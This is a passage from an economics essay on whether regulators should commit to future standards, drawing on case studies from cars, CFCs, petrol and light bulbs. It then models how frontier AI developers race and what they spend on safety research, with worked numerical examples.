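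The statistical analysis adds less evidence than the timing does. Lee and colleagues measure how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of the control devices on each car. They assume this cost didn't change between 1970 and 1972, when the announcement should have mattered most. They also compare patents with costs in earlier years, although a firm preparing for a standard responds to future costs. With this measure, patents rise with strictness in 1970–73 and in 1990–93. But a companion study, Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, estimates a single average effect for 1968 to 1998 and finds no significant relationship for emission controls. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso attribute this to the 1980s, when no new limits took effect.

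There is also very little data from before the law. The companion study starts two years earlier and finds 2,108 patents, only ten more. If both counts come from the same search, firms applied for about five patents a year before 1970, which would make the jump after the law very large. But the number could also be that low because the search missed older patents.

Carmakers with a larger market share took out more patents. This is consistent with the worked example, in which a large developer does less research relative to its size than small ones do, because a large firm could have more patents in total but fewer relative to its size.

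### Whether carmakers delayed on purpose

Puller reports that analysts have blamed the postponements on carmakers deliberately slowing their research, and he cites, among others, an early version of Gerard and Lave's *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005). In *Time for a U-Turn* (2017), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, accuses the companies of colluding and deliberately delaying progress, but this accusation doesn't measure how much research they held back.

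From 1969, a consent decree (a court-approved settlement) forbade the carmakers to share research on emission controls. The decree shows that the government took possible collusion seriously, but it also made collusion harder, so Yao's model of joint research fits the 1960s better than the 1970s. According to Vinsel, the decree also created an "information vacuum". The EPA spent 1972 to 1975 holding hearings and making its own technical assessments to find out what the companies could do.

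The companies' behaviour in the 1970s looks more like rivalry than joint restraint. Honda met the 1975 interim limits with a new type of engine, and Chrysler introduced one that burned a leaner fuel mixture. Ford and General Motors both used catalytic converters but developed different designs. The ratchet effect may still have slowed each company somewhat, but it did not stop their research as it does for Puller's monopolist.

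Postponement may also have been sensible. Bresnahan and Yao (1985), in *The Nonpecuniary Costs of Automobile Emissions Standards*, estimated what buyers lost because cars drove less well. Under the first standards of the 1970s, this loss was larger than either the cost of the control equipment or the cost of the extra fuel. Better technology later made strict limits much cheaper to meet. If Congress had insisted on the full limits in 1975, cars would probably have been much worse. The regulator therefore could not tell from a request for more time whether a carmaker was manipulating it or telling the truth.

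Suppliers of catalytic converters had a second government policy supporting their market, in addition to the limits. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* describes rules, introduced from 1974, that required unleaded petrol for new cars with converters.

### Airbags as a comparison

The same carmakers faced another demanding standard in 1970, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also a new agency, required them to protect people in a crash without relying on seat belts. The rule applied to front seats from July 1973 and to all seats a year later, and the government made clear that it had airbags in mind. Lee and colleagues regard the two cases as close to an ideal natural experiment because the industry, country and starting date were the same.

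In 1971 NHTSA accepted an alternative to airbags, a system that prevented a car from starting until people fastened their belts, and Ford chose it. General Motors tested airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets, ordered 100,000 sensor systems and offered airbags as an option from 1974. It sold only 10,000 cars with airbags and dropped the option. Airbags did not return until the late 1980s, when Chrysler made them standard in its domestic cars.

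In a 2002 paper that Lee and colleagues summarise, Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to credibility. NHTSA could postpone its own rule, while longer delays to the exhaust limits required an act of Congress. Carmakers therefore had more to gain from resisting the airbag rule. This comparison is the best evidence from the car industry for the value of commitment, because only one of the two regulators could easily back down.

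Patent applications for safety technology and emission controls followed much the same path, rising in the 1970s, falling in the 1980s and rising again in the 1990s. If credibility made the difference, it seems to have affected what carmakers sold more than what they and their suppliers invented. Part of the similarity may be unrelated to either rule, since patents for both technologies in this study moved with car patents in general.

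Lee and colleagues also find that airbag patents, but not seat belt patents, rose with the cost of complying with safety rules. They take this as evidence that regulation encouraged airbag research, whereas earlier writers had credited customers' growing willingness to pay for safety. But the cost measure rises when carmakers install airbags for any reason, so it can't easily separate the effect of the law from that of demand.

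### California's zero-emission mandate

In 1990 California required carmakers to phase in vehicles that produce no exhaust emissions. According to Puller, the state rolled back the schedule several times because few such vehicles were commercially feasible. Unlike Congress in 1970, California was requiring a different kind of car, because petrol engines could not meet the limit.

The mandate still led to some research. Lee and colleagues credit it with the development of electric vehicles and very clean petrol cars, including hybrids. The state revised the mandate, including its rules for vehicles that only partly met the goal, as it learned what the industry could build. It in effect moved from a fixed standard towards discretion, and firms put some of their research into the vehicles closest to the goal that they could sell.

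The rollbacks fit the time inconsistency in Kleit's account of fuel economy rules, but they don't show why the firms weren't ready. Puller notes that advocates of electric vehicles accused carmakers of suppressing fuel cell technology to discourage regulation. But batteries and fuel cells may not have been good enough in the 1990s. The slow progress and the weaker rule that followed are consistent with both a ratchet model and an honest failure to develop the technology.

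Fuel prices may explain some of the later research. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2012) studied car patents across 80 countries and found that firms did relatively more research on clean technologies, such as electric and hybrid cars, when fuel cost more. A rise in hybrid patents after 1990 would therefore not by itself show that the mandate caused it.

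Carmakers have sometimes wanted regulators to commit to future rules. In the late 1990s the EPA offered them a voluntary national programme that was stricter than the existing federal limits and became binding on any company that joined. Lee and colleagues report that the carmakers accepted because the EPA promised stable rules and aligned federal and Californian standards. Unlike the lone developer in the worked example, these firms accepted a stricter standard in return for a promise, though avoiding different rules in different states may have mattered to them as much as stability.

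### DuPont and the ban on CFCs

CFCs, chemicals once used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 international agreement, limited them and led to a phase-out during the 1990s. DuPont had been a leading producer since 1930, but smaller companies had entered the market and pushed prices down. Puller reports that DuPont and the British company ICI invested heavily in substitutes, with DuPont alone spending more than $400 million, while smaller producers were far behind. DuPont supported the limits and later announced that it would begin its own phase-out a year early.

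This fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better than the car cases do. DuPont had the substitutes, most of its competitors didn't, and a ban would replace a crowded market with one that had few sellers. Puller quotes the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, who said the negotiations were about "who was going to gain an edge over who". But he and some of the analysts Puller cites were describing other people's motives.

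A simpler explanation is that DuPont expected a ban and needed something to sell afterwards. A company with no competitors would have had the same reason to develop substitutes. Knowing when DuPont spent the money would help distinguish the two explanations, but Puller gives only the total. Spending before the protocol would suggest that DuPont hoped to influence the agreement, or at least expected one, while spending afterwards could simply be preparation.

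A firm may support a strict standard without having done research to bring it about. In the 1980s Chrysler favoured a higher fuel economy standard than General Motors and Ford did. It had dropped many of its large cars, so it would have gained from a stricter rule without inventing anything.

### Unocal and California's petrol

In the late 1980s the oil company Unocal began studying petrol formulas that would reduce exhaust emissions. It applied for its first patent in December 1990, while the California Air Resources Board was preparing a standard for cleaner petrol. The board relied on refiners to show which formulas were affordable. In June 1991 Unocal presented results showing that some changes to petrol were relatively cheap, and in November the board adopted a standard that overlapped with important parts of Unocal's patent application.

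Unocal then amended a patent application in 1992 to match the standard more closely. It received the patent in 1994 and announced in January 1995 that it would charge royalties, about a year and a half before the standard took effect. Other refiners sued to invalidate the patent and lost. The courts allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed it.

Puller presents this as a case of research that tightened a standard and raised rivals' costs. A court set the royalty, so its size is known, but Unocal's intentions are less certain. In a 2003 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had hidden its patent plans so that the board would adopt its formula, and that its officials had discussed this strategy internally. An early ruling dismissed the complaint on the ground that antitrust law doesn't punish misrepresentation in political lobbying,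 without deciding whether the allegations were true.

The case also reverses the hold-up problem in Laffont and Tirole's model, where the inventor loses out. In California, the board set a standard, refiners prepared to meet it, and the inventor then asked for payment. Because the board had waited for research before choosing the standard, it depended on what the researchers told it. Unocal disclosed that the method worked but not that the company intended to own it. A regulator in this position could ask firms to declare their patents before it adopts a standard.

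The announcement probably didn't prompt Unocal's research, which began before the board chose its standard. Carmakers and refiners had also set up a joint research project on cleaner petrol in October 1989. Unocal belonged to it but continued its own laboratory work. Puller argues that this freedom to work independently matters because companies can't use a joint project to hold back research if any member can go ahead alone.

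### Efficient light bulbs

Congress announced in 2007 that it would ban the manufacture and import of ordinary light bulbs below a minimum efficiency. The ban took effect in stages from 2012 to 2014, as planned, starting with the brightest bulbs. California began a year earlier. In *Technology Adoption and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Armitage (2022) used sales data from 2010 to 2018 to estimate what would have happened with different dates for the ban.

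Three kinds of bulb could replace the old ones. Halogen bulbs were about 30 per cent more efficient, and most of those on sale barely met the minimum. Compact fluorescent bulbs (CFLs) and light-emitting diodes (LEDs) saved much more energy, but good LEDs for ordinary lamps were only just reaching the market in 2012 and were expensive. An early standard therefore pushed some households into buying the wrong replacement. A CFL could last 8,000 hours, compared with 1,000 for an old bulb, so a household that bought one in 2012 might not need a new bulb when LEDs became cheap.

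Armitage estimates that starting the standard in 2018 instead of 2012 would have increased LED sales over the period by 29 or 36 per cent (the paper gives both figures). The early standard was still worthwhile, because it saved energy straight away. In most of her simulations, environmental harm is lowest when the standard begins in 2012 and subsidies for CFLs end after 2014.

Her estimates cover sales, not research. She argues that a smaller early market for LEDs could make firms less willing to invest in them, and calculates that delaying the standard would have increased sales as much as if LED prices had fallen half a percentage point faster each quarter. But much of the research that made LEDs possible had causes other than the standard. Scientists discovered the blue LED in the early 1990s, manufacturers then developed the technology for screens, and the US Department of Energy offered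 a prize for an LED that could replace a 60-watt bulb, which Philips won.

Congress chose the minimum in 2007 without knowing how good LEDs would be. Halogen bulbs could meet it, so manufacturers had little reason to develop anything better. The problem was this lack of information, not the ratchet effect or rivalry. A second stage, due in 2020, would have removed halogens as well, but it faced legal challenges under the Trump administration, and its future was still uncertain when Armitage wrote. A contingent rule could have tied the stricter stage to the price of LEDs from the beginning, so manufacturers would have known what would trigger it.

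### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Measuring the effect of an announcement on research would require knowing how much research the same industry would have done without it. Puller says that a test of his model would need firms that face both fixed and responsive regulation, or regulators that differ in their ability to commit. The comparison between exhaust limits and airbags comes close to the latter, but it involves only two technologies, and they differed in more than their regulators. For example, drivers could refuse to pay for an airbag, but every new car had to meet the exhaust limits.

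Another approach is to compare firms from different countries. Lee and colleagues find that patents by six leading American companies rose with the strictness of the exhaust rules in 1970–73, even after accounting for patents by foreign companies. They find no such difference in the early 1990s. But foreign carmakers that sold cars in the United States faced the same limits, so the comparison shows at most that American firms responded more strongly at first, not what an unregulated industry would have done.

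Lee and colleagues cite similar evidence from other fields. In studies of power stations by Popp and by Taylor and colleagues, rules on sulphur emissions led to better equipment for cleaning exhaust gases. Finkelstein found that companies began more clinical trials of vaccines after US health policies raised the expected returns. Those policies created demand and did not impose a standard, so the finding is mainly relevant to firms that sell a method to others. Such firms seem to do more research when they expect customers, which is an assumption in the models of a dominant seller.

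These cases provide little data on research spending. Patent counts measure inventions, not spending, and they omit methods that firms keep secret, which are the ones a firm would hide from a regulator. Lee and colleagues also say they can't rule out that firms paid for research on cleaner exhausts by cutting other projects. DuPont's $400 million is the only research budget in any of these cases, and there is no estimate of what the company would have spent without the ban.

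The choice of cases also makes announcements look more effective than they may be. Catalytic converters and CFC substitutes are well known because they worked. Researchers have less to study when firms persuade a government to drop a proposal before it becomes law, or when a standard produces no new technology. The airbag rule and the zero-emission mandate are useful partly because they show what happens when regulators do not keep to a standard.

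These cases can therefore show that research followed an announcement and what kind of technology resulted, but not how much of the spending the announcement caused. To measure that, a regulator would have to start collecting firms' research budgets for each project before announcing anything, and continue after any postponement.

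## AI developers: how few there are, how they compete and what they spend on safety

In the economic models, the best policy depends on whether there is one firm, a few or many, and most of the models assume that the regulator can see what research has achieved. In late 2026 it is possible to roughly count the leading AI developers, but not to say what they spend on safety.

### Who is at the frontier

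In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put Anthropic first, ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. It warned that the lead might not last, particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI programme. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the company's stock market registration, says that Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI and others by the third quarter.

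By a reasonable count, five American developers are at or near the frontier: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The number would be higher if it included Chinese developers and lower if it included only companies that have recently led. All five signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026, as did the chipmaker Nvidia.

In the worked example, five equal developers that don't race each do 1.6 units of research under discretion, compared with 2 under commitment, and society loses only about 0.3 of a possible net gain of 40 per developer. If one of the five made up half the industry, its research would fall to about 1.0, while the other four would do about 1.7 each. The lead in AI changes hands within months, which suggests that no developer has that large a share yet. Judged only by the number of developers, AI in 2026 is closer to the case where timing matters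 little than to Puller's monopoly.

### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic filed publicly for a share offering on 26 October 2026. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year and had $16.3 billion in revenue, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic gave no figure for safety research in an earlier draft of the prospectus, according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In that draft, it said that the returns on safety investments were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

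An Anthropic blog post gives the nearest thing to a spending figure. During one week in July 2026, safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's computing power for AI research and development. In research driven by AI systems, the share was 12 per cent. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that the 6 per cent is based on best-effort labels for a single week.

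If that week was typical of the first half of 2026, safety research accounted for at most 6 per cent of Anthropic's spending on computing, or about $540 million in six months. The true figure would be lower, because some computing power serves customers. Gan calculates from the accounts that paying customers used at most 27 per cent of it. If all the rest went to research, safety research would account for about $390 million, but some of the rest went to free users and internal use. Neither amount includes salaries.

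Anthropic may not be able to produce a better figure for past years. Its registration statement describes a single pool of computing power that the company assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Any split would also depend on what counts as safety research, since some of it also makes models more capable.

The company also says it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up, and it delayed training one powerful model over security concerns. Such delays cost money but don't necessarily produce new safety methods. A developer could therefore sacrifice a good deal for safety while spending little on research, or the reverse.

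### Percentages that don't compare

OpenAI was also preparing to go public in 2026. Estimates that Gan cites suggest OpenAI put about three quarters of its computing spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. The estimates don't separate safety from other research.

In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team doing this work in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. Fortune magazine reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received computing power on the promised scale.

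Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the amount pledged would have shrunk as a share of its total computing power, because it was a fifth of the 2023 total. After four years, that amount would be 1.25 per cent of the total if the total doubled every year, and less than 0.1 per cent if it doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for the industry's near future.

Gan's model starts by assuming that a developer gives 5 per cent of its computing power to safety, 50 per cent to making models more capable and 45 per cent to customers. The 5 per cent is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 6 per cent because it is a share of all computing power, including the part used for customers. Safety gets about 9 per cent of the developer's research computing, which excludes that part.

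| Figure | Share of what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | All of a developer's computing power | Assumption in Gan's model |
| 6% | Anthropic's research computing, one week in July 2026 | Company's own estimate |
| 20% | Computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023, over four years | Pledge |
| One third or more | AI research and development budgets | Recommendation by Bengio and other researchers in 2024, for safety and ethical use |

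No dataset measures safety spending consistently across developers or over time. Counts of safety staff or published papers would be a poor substitute, because one researcher may use a thousand times as much computing power as another, and a company can leave its most useful results unpublished.

### Speed against safety

Firms in the models of pollution compete for customers, but AI developers also compete to be first. Anthropic says in its draft prospectus that new AI models drive usage and revenue, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Researchers and chips assigned to safety can't also be used to speed up the next release.

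*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm gives a smaller share to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

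The model also has a critical number of firms, above which they race even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. When there are fewer firms, they expect to gain from achieving AGI. In an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she works, Dziuda explains that firms race because a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well "participate and hope to be the one that wins".

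Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race. If the number of firms is below the same critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. To tell whether the present five developers are above or below it, a regulator would need to know how much each expects to gain by winning and how likely a catastrophe is.

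The result about the number of firms depends on dividing a fixed pool of money and computing power among them, but the AI industry's pool is growing quickly. Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 were almost four times those of a year earlier. A new developer that brings its own investors could increase the total amount of safety research, even as competition lowers the share of resources that each developer devotes to it.

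### When two firms hold back

Firms in that model choose once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, after seeing what the other has done. The paper came after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for AI development to slow so that safety research could catch up.

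In their model, safety is a threshold that rises at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Disaster is impossible while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm is above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the risk per year may rise as the gap widens. Pausing doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches up. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but both firms' profits grow if they advance together.

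Suppose the two firms are level, exactly at the safety threshold. They can race, or they can pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. If the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, both do better by pacing when

yearly risk of disaster > (1 − g) × growth of profits when both race,

where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If profits would grow by 10 per cent a year in a race and safety advances at half speed, pacing costs them 5 percentage points of growth. They would therefore prefer to race together unless the risk exceeded 5 per cent a year. That is a lot of danger to accept, and it follows from counting only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to hold back.

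Fudenberg and Koh find that, of racing and pacing, only racing is stable when the risk is low and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can happen, because a firm will race if it expects its rival to race and pace if it expects its rival to pace. Firms that want to pace may therefore still end up racing. Pacing is more likely when safety progresses faster, the risk is higher or firms care more about the future. But even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing remains possible when the risk is low enough.

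Pacing is also harder to sustain when a firm can develop a model long before anyone outside sees it. The firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain by breaking away.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race. In its model, the catastrophe enters every competitor's calculation in the same way, so it cancels out when each decides when to deploy. The disagreement depends on whether one firm's restraint makes a disaster less likely. A firm gains no safety by waiting if its rival will go ahead regardless, but it may if the rival watches and responds, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

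Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety progress as given, so their model doesn't predict what either firm would spend on safety research. If the firms could pay to raise the threshold, which they share, each would benefit from the other's spending and might wait for it.

### More developers, weaker ratchet, harder race

Adding developers therefore weakens the ratchet effect, but it can also increase how far safety research sets a developer back in the race. In Puller's model, by contrast, rivalry encouraged research.

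The worked example can include both effects. Suppose each unit of research slows a developer down, so that it loses 0.4 in business to each of its rivals. With n developers, the penalty for one unit is 0.4(n − 1). Under discretion, a developer now stops when

8 + k = 8/n + 5k + 0.4(n − 1), which gives k = 2(1 − 1/n) − 0.1(n − 1).

If the regulator commits to a future standard, the best one to promise is still 10, and each developer does 2 − 0.08(n − 1) units of safety research. The penalty shifts gains from one developer to another, so society loses only because developers do less research.

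| Developers | Research by each: discretion, no race | Discretion, race | Commitment, race | Net gain per developer: discretion, race | Commitment, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 40 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 37.6 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 37.6 | 38.7 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 32 | 34.2 |

When developers race, safety research under discretion peaks at four or five developers and then falls, until twenty developers do as little as a monopolist. The peak depends on the particular numbers used, and the rise and fall also depends on assuming that each new rival adds the same penalty. If the penalty levelled off after the first few rivals, more developers could still mean more research.

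The race also gives the regulator a reason to commit that is absent from the earlier models. Under discretion, the race reduces research, and the regulator responds with a more lenient standard, which makes research even less worthwhile. A committed regulator doesn't loosen the standard in response, so the race does less damage. In the example with ten developers, commitment is worth 1.1 per developer when they race and less than 0.1 when they don't.

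### When a common standard removes the penalty

Intuitively, a rule for all AI companies would end the race to cut safety. Bueno de Mesquita gives this as a reason why the companies might sincerely ask for regulation, because common constraints relieve the pressure on each of them to keep up. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's registration contains much the same argument, since the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. By contrast, the lone developer in the worked example preferred a regulator that could not commit.

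Yet in the table above, every developer faces the same promised standard of 10, and the race still reduces research. A developer can do little research, pay more to comply with the standard, and keep its place in the race. A rule that required each developer to do 2 units of research would eliminate the penalty, because nobody could get ahead in the race by doing less. But the regulator would have to observe the research and distinguish it from work on capabilities, which Gan considers harder than tracking computing power.

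A safety standard can also give developers who want to release first a reason to do safety research. This happens if they are not allowed to release a model until it passes, and if research is the quickest way to pass. It doesn't happen when existing methods are good enough to pass, or when a developer can pass the test without making its model safer.

The standard also has to cover the main rivals. If it covered three of the five developers and removed the penalty only among them, each of the three would still lose business to the other two, so half of the original penalty would remain. Developers must also believe that the regulator will enforce the rule even if none of them is ready to meet it. If they expect the regulator to back down, spending time on safety again puts them at a disadvantage. In the intermediate cases of Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a rule could help just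 by convincing each firm that the other will hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. If a common standard drove smaller developers out, it would ease the race but give each remaining developer more influence over the next standard. That would strengthen the ratchet effect.

### Which firm in the chain the standard covers

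Many AI products involve two companies. A provider trains a general model, and a specialist adapts it for customers such as hospitals or law firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* shows that a safety standard aimed at the specialist can make the final product less safe than it would be with no standard.

In a simplified example with made-up numbers, each unit of safety in the final product brings in 8 of revenue, which the two companies have agreed to split equally. Adding x units of safety costs either company x²/2. The provider goes first.

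| Rule | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Provider's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| Final product must reach 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 28 | 3.5 |
| Provider must reach 8 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 40 |
| Provider must reach 8, final product 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 32 |

The companies would reach 8 without a rule, but a requirement of 7 can backfire because the provider then knows that the specialist must bring the product up to 7 whatever the provider does. The provider leaves all the work to the specialist and still collects half the revenue. In the paper, a requirement backfires only when it is no higher than the level companies would reach unregulated, and never when it covers the provider alone.

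Both companies are better off under the rule in the last row than without regulation. Each would like the other to do more, but neither will do so alone, because it would pay the whole cost and receive half the revenue. The paper calls such a rule a commitment device. "Commitment" here refers to the rule binding the two companies to each other, not to whether the regulator might later change the standard.

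Tsoy doesn't find that weak rules backfire, and attributes the difference to the other model's simple cost formula and its lack of downstream competition and bargaining. The bargaining probably matters a good deal, because Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees after the safety training. If the provider left everything to the specialist, as in the second row, the specialist's costs would rise from 8 to 24.5, and it would offer a lower fee. A revenue share fixed beforehand spares the provider that loss. Whether a weak rule backfires may therefore depend on the contracts AI companies use, which are mostly private.

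### No direct comparison of the two timings

No published model of AI developers appears to directly compare commitment with discretion. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine commitment by firms, not by the regulator, and find that a firm that can credibly promise to move more slowly leads its competitors to slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms will restrain themselves, but their model has no government. The two supply-chain models take the standard as given.

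Gan comes closest, with a regulator that must commit to a rule before it knows how well safety research works. Gan compares that rule with the one a fully informed regulator would choose. However, the model's single developer has no aims of its own and divides its computing power as the regulator directs. Because the developer can't hold back research to influence the rule, the comparison measures what the regulator loses through ignorance and leaves out the ratchet effect.

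To settle the matter, a model would need several developers that race, do their own safety research and expect the regulator to react to the results. It would also need an estimate of how far a developer falls behind by moving people and chips to safety. The worked example set this at 0.4 for each rival, a value chosen for convenience. At 0.1, ten developers under discretion would each do about 1.6 units of research instead of 0.9, and commitment would be worth about 0.3 per developer instead of 1.1.

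## Safety research that is shared or publicly paid for

The developers in the worked example pay for their own safety research and keep the results to themselves. In practice, competitors can often use a developer's results, because the developer publishes them or an employee takes them to another company. Governments and foundations also pay for research that anyone can use. These two kinds of shared research affect a developer's incentives differently, because a developer that expects competitors to copy its results can respond by doing less research, while public research goes ahead whatever the developer does.

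### When competitors can copy the results

Puller repeated his simulation of two equal firms under discretion, varying how much of each firm's research the other could use for free. The third column, calculated from his results, adds the research each firm copies to the research it does itself.

| Share copied | Research by each firm | Research each can use | Standard | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
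| 0% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.265 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.266 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.265 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.262 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.258 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.258 |

Copying weakens the incentive to raise rivals' costs. When each firm can copy 80 per cent of the other's research, neither does any, like Puller's monopolist. A little copying may do no harm, since at 20 per cent the firms have nearly the same methods as they would without copying and spend less on them, but the gain in welfare is too small to mean much.

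The table covers only the case where the regulator has discretion. Puller's formulas imply that if the regulator had fixed the standard at 0.90 in advance, each firm would do about 0.10 units of research without copying and 0.06 if 80 per cent of the research were copied. Copying helps a competitor, so it discourages research under a fixed standard too, but doesn't stop it entirely. Puller concludes that a lack of commitment can be harmful even with several firms if they can't protect their inventions.

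The worked example gives a similar result for two developers that don't compete for customers. Without sharing, each does 1 unit of research under discretion. Suppose now that each can use half of the other's results. One more unit of research then raises the average by 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the standard rises by the same amount. The developer stops when

8 + 1.5k = 0.75 × 8 + 5k, which gives k = 0.57.

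If two developers can each use all of the other's results, one more unit of research by either raises the standard by a full unit, as a monopolist's research would, and neither does any. Adding more developers doesn't weaken this effect on the standard, because every discovery lowers every developer's costs.

| Share copied | Research by each: discretion | Research by each: promised standard of 10 | Best standard to promise | Research by each: best promise | Net gain per developer: discretion | Net gain per developer: best promise |
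|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Half | 0.57 | 2 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 38.4 | 53.3 |
| All | 0 | 2 | 20 | 4 | 32 | 80 |

If the regulator promises a standard of 10, research stays at 2 however much the developers share, although sharing lets each discovery help both of them. The regulator can get more research by promising a stricter standard. The value of commitment rises from 2 per developer with no sharing to about 15 when half is shared.

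But sharing also makes the promise harder to keep. Without sharing, the regulator has no reason to go back on its promise once the developers have done the research. With half the results shared, the regulator promises a standard of 13.3 but would prefer 12 once the research is done, because the extra strictness served only to make developers do research that benefits others.

A subsidy avoids this problem. If the government pays a third of the research costs and promises a standard of 14.5, each developer does about 4.4 units of research, and the net gain rises to 58.2, assuming that raising public money has no side effects. The regulator would still choose 14.5 after seeing the research. Under discretion, each developer does only 1.1 units with the same subsidy. A lone developer under discretion does no research unless the government pays more than 80 per cent of the cost.

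Economists often recommend combining a price on harm with public support for research. The Hamilton Project's *A US Innovation Strategy for Climate Change Mitigation* (2023) presents economist Richard Newell's proposal to price greenhouse gases, offer permanent tax credits for research, and roughly double federal climate research funding to about $8 billion a year. The price addresses the harm from emissions, while the credits and public funding are meant for spillovers.

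Developers could also run a joint project. If two developers share everything and the standard is fixed at 10, each would contribute 4 units, twice what it would do alone. If the regulator kept discretion over the standard, they would agree to do nothing. Puller also describes a model by Hackett in which a firm that innovates alone and succeeds has a reason to lobby for regulation, because complying would cost its rivals more. Partners in a joint project would have no such advantage over one another.

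### Whether the public has to pay

The promise in 13.3 illustrates a more general argument about climate policy. Montgomery and Smith (2007), in *Emissions Trading and Incentives for Technology Development*, claimed that no system of carbon prices can give firms a credible reason to do long-term research. A firm that invents a clean technology needs a carbon price high enough to recover the cost of its research. Once the technology exists, a lower price is enough to make others use it, and a high price harms the economy. The government therefore does best by announcing a high price and then surprising the inventor with a lower one, so a price high enough to reward research is "inherently not credible".

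Patents don't solve the problem. Montgomery and Smith add that the basic scientific advances they think are needed can't be patented, that many inventions build on one another, and that the returns may arrive after a patent expires. They conclude that carbon prices can spread existing technology but can't create enough new technology, so governments have to return to "the business of R&D".

They discuss funding research through grants, tax credits and public laboratories, which cover its cost, or through prizes, which reward success. They prefer prizes because firms then choose what to try and bear the risk of failure. But a prize, like Laffont and Tirole's purchase contract, depends on a later government being willing to pay. A grant paid before the work starts avoids this problem, although the government may end up paying for research that fails.

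Datta and Somanathan (2016), in *Climate Policy and Innovation in the Absence of Commitment*, reach a less pessimistic conclusion. They point out that Montgomery and Smith assume a competitive research sector in which inventors can't keep the returns from their work. In their model, a single firm does research to make clean energy cheaper and keeps the results to itself, while many other firms produce dirty energy. The government is committed to either a tax or a quota with tradable permits, but it sets the level after seeing the research results.

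The numbers from their simulation show what happens if dirty energy costs nothing to make and each unit does harm worth 10. Clean energy costs 75 a unit at first, so nobody uses it. Suppose research could cut that cost to zero. Their formulas give these results:

| After successful research | Tax | Quota |
|---|---|---|
| Price of energy | About 0 | 20 |
| Clean firm's earnings | About 0 | 400 |
| Society's gain, before the cost of research | 950 | 150 |

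Under the tax, the government needs only a tiny rate to drive out dirty energy, and the clean firm can't charge more than that rate. The firm foresees this and does no research, so society loses a possible gain of 950. Laffont and Tirole's inventor earned nothing for much the same reason.

Under the quota, the government allows less dirty energy because a clean alternative exists. The clean firm's customers then have few other options, and the firm earns 400. It will therefore do research that costs up to 400, even though society gains only 150. A subsidy can only add research that costs more than 400, so it makes society worse off.

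The results change when each additional unit of dirty energy costs more to produce than the last, as when mines have to go deeper. The clean firm can then keep part of the market even if the tax is low. If the cost rises by 1 with each unit, the paper's formulas imply that successful research earns the firm about 2,180 under a tax, while society gains 2,420. Research that costs 2,300 is then worth doing, but the firm won't do it without more incentive. The government could promise a slightly higher tax, but a subsidy is better because it lets the tax stay at the right level for existing technology.

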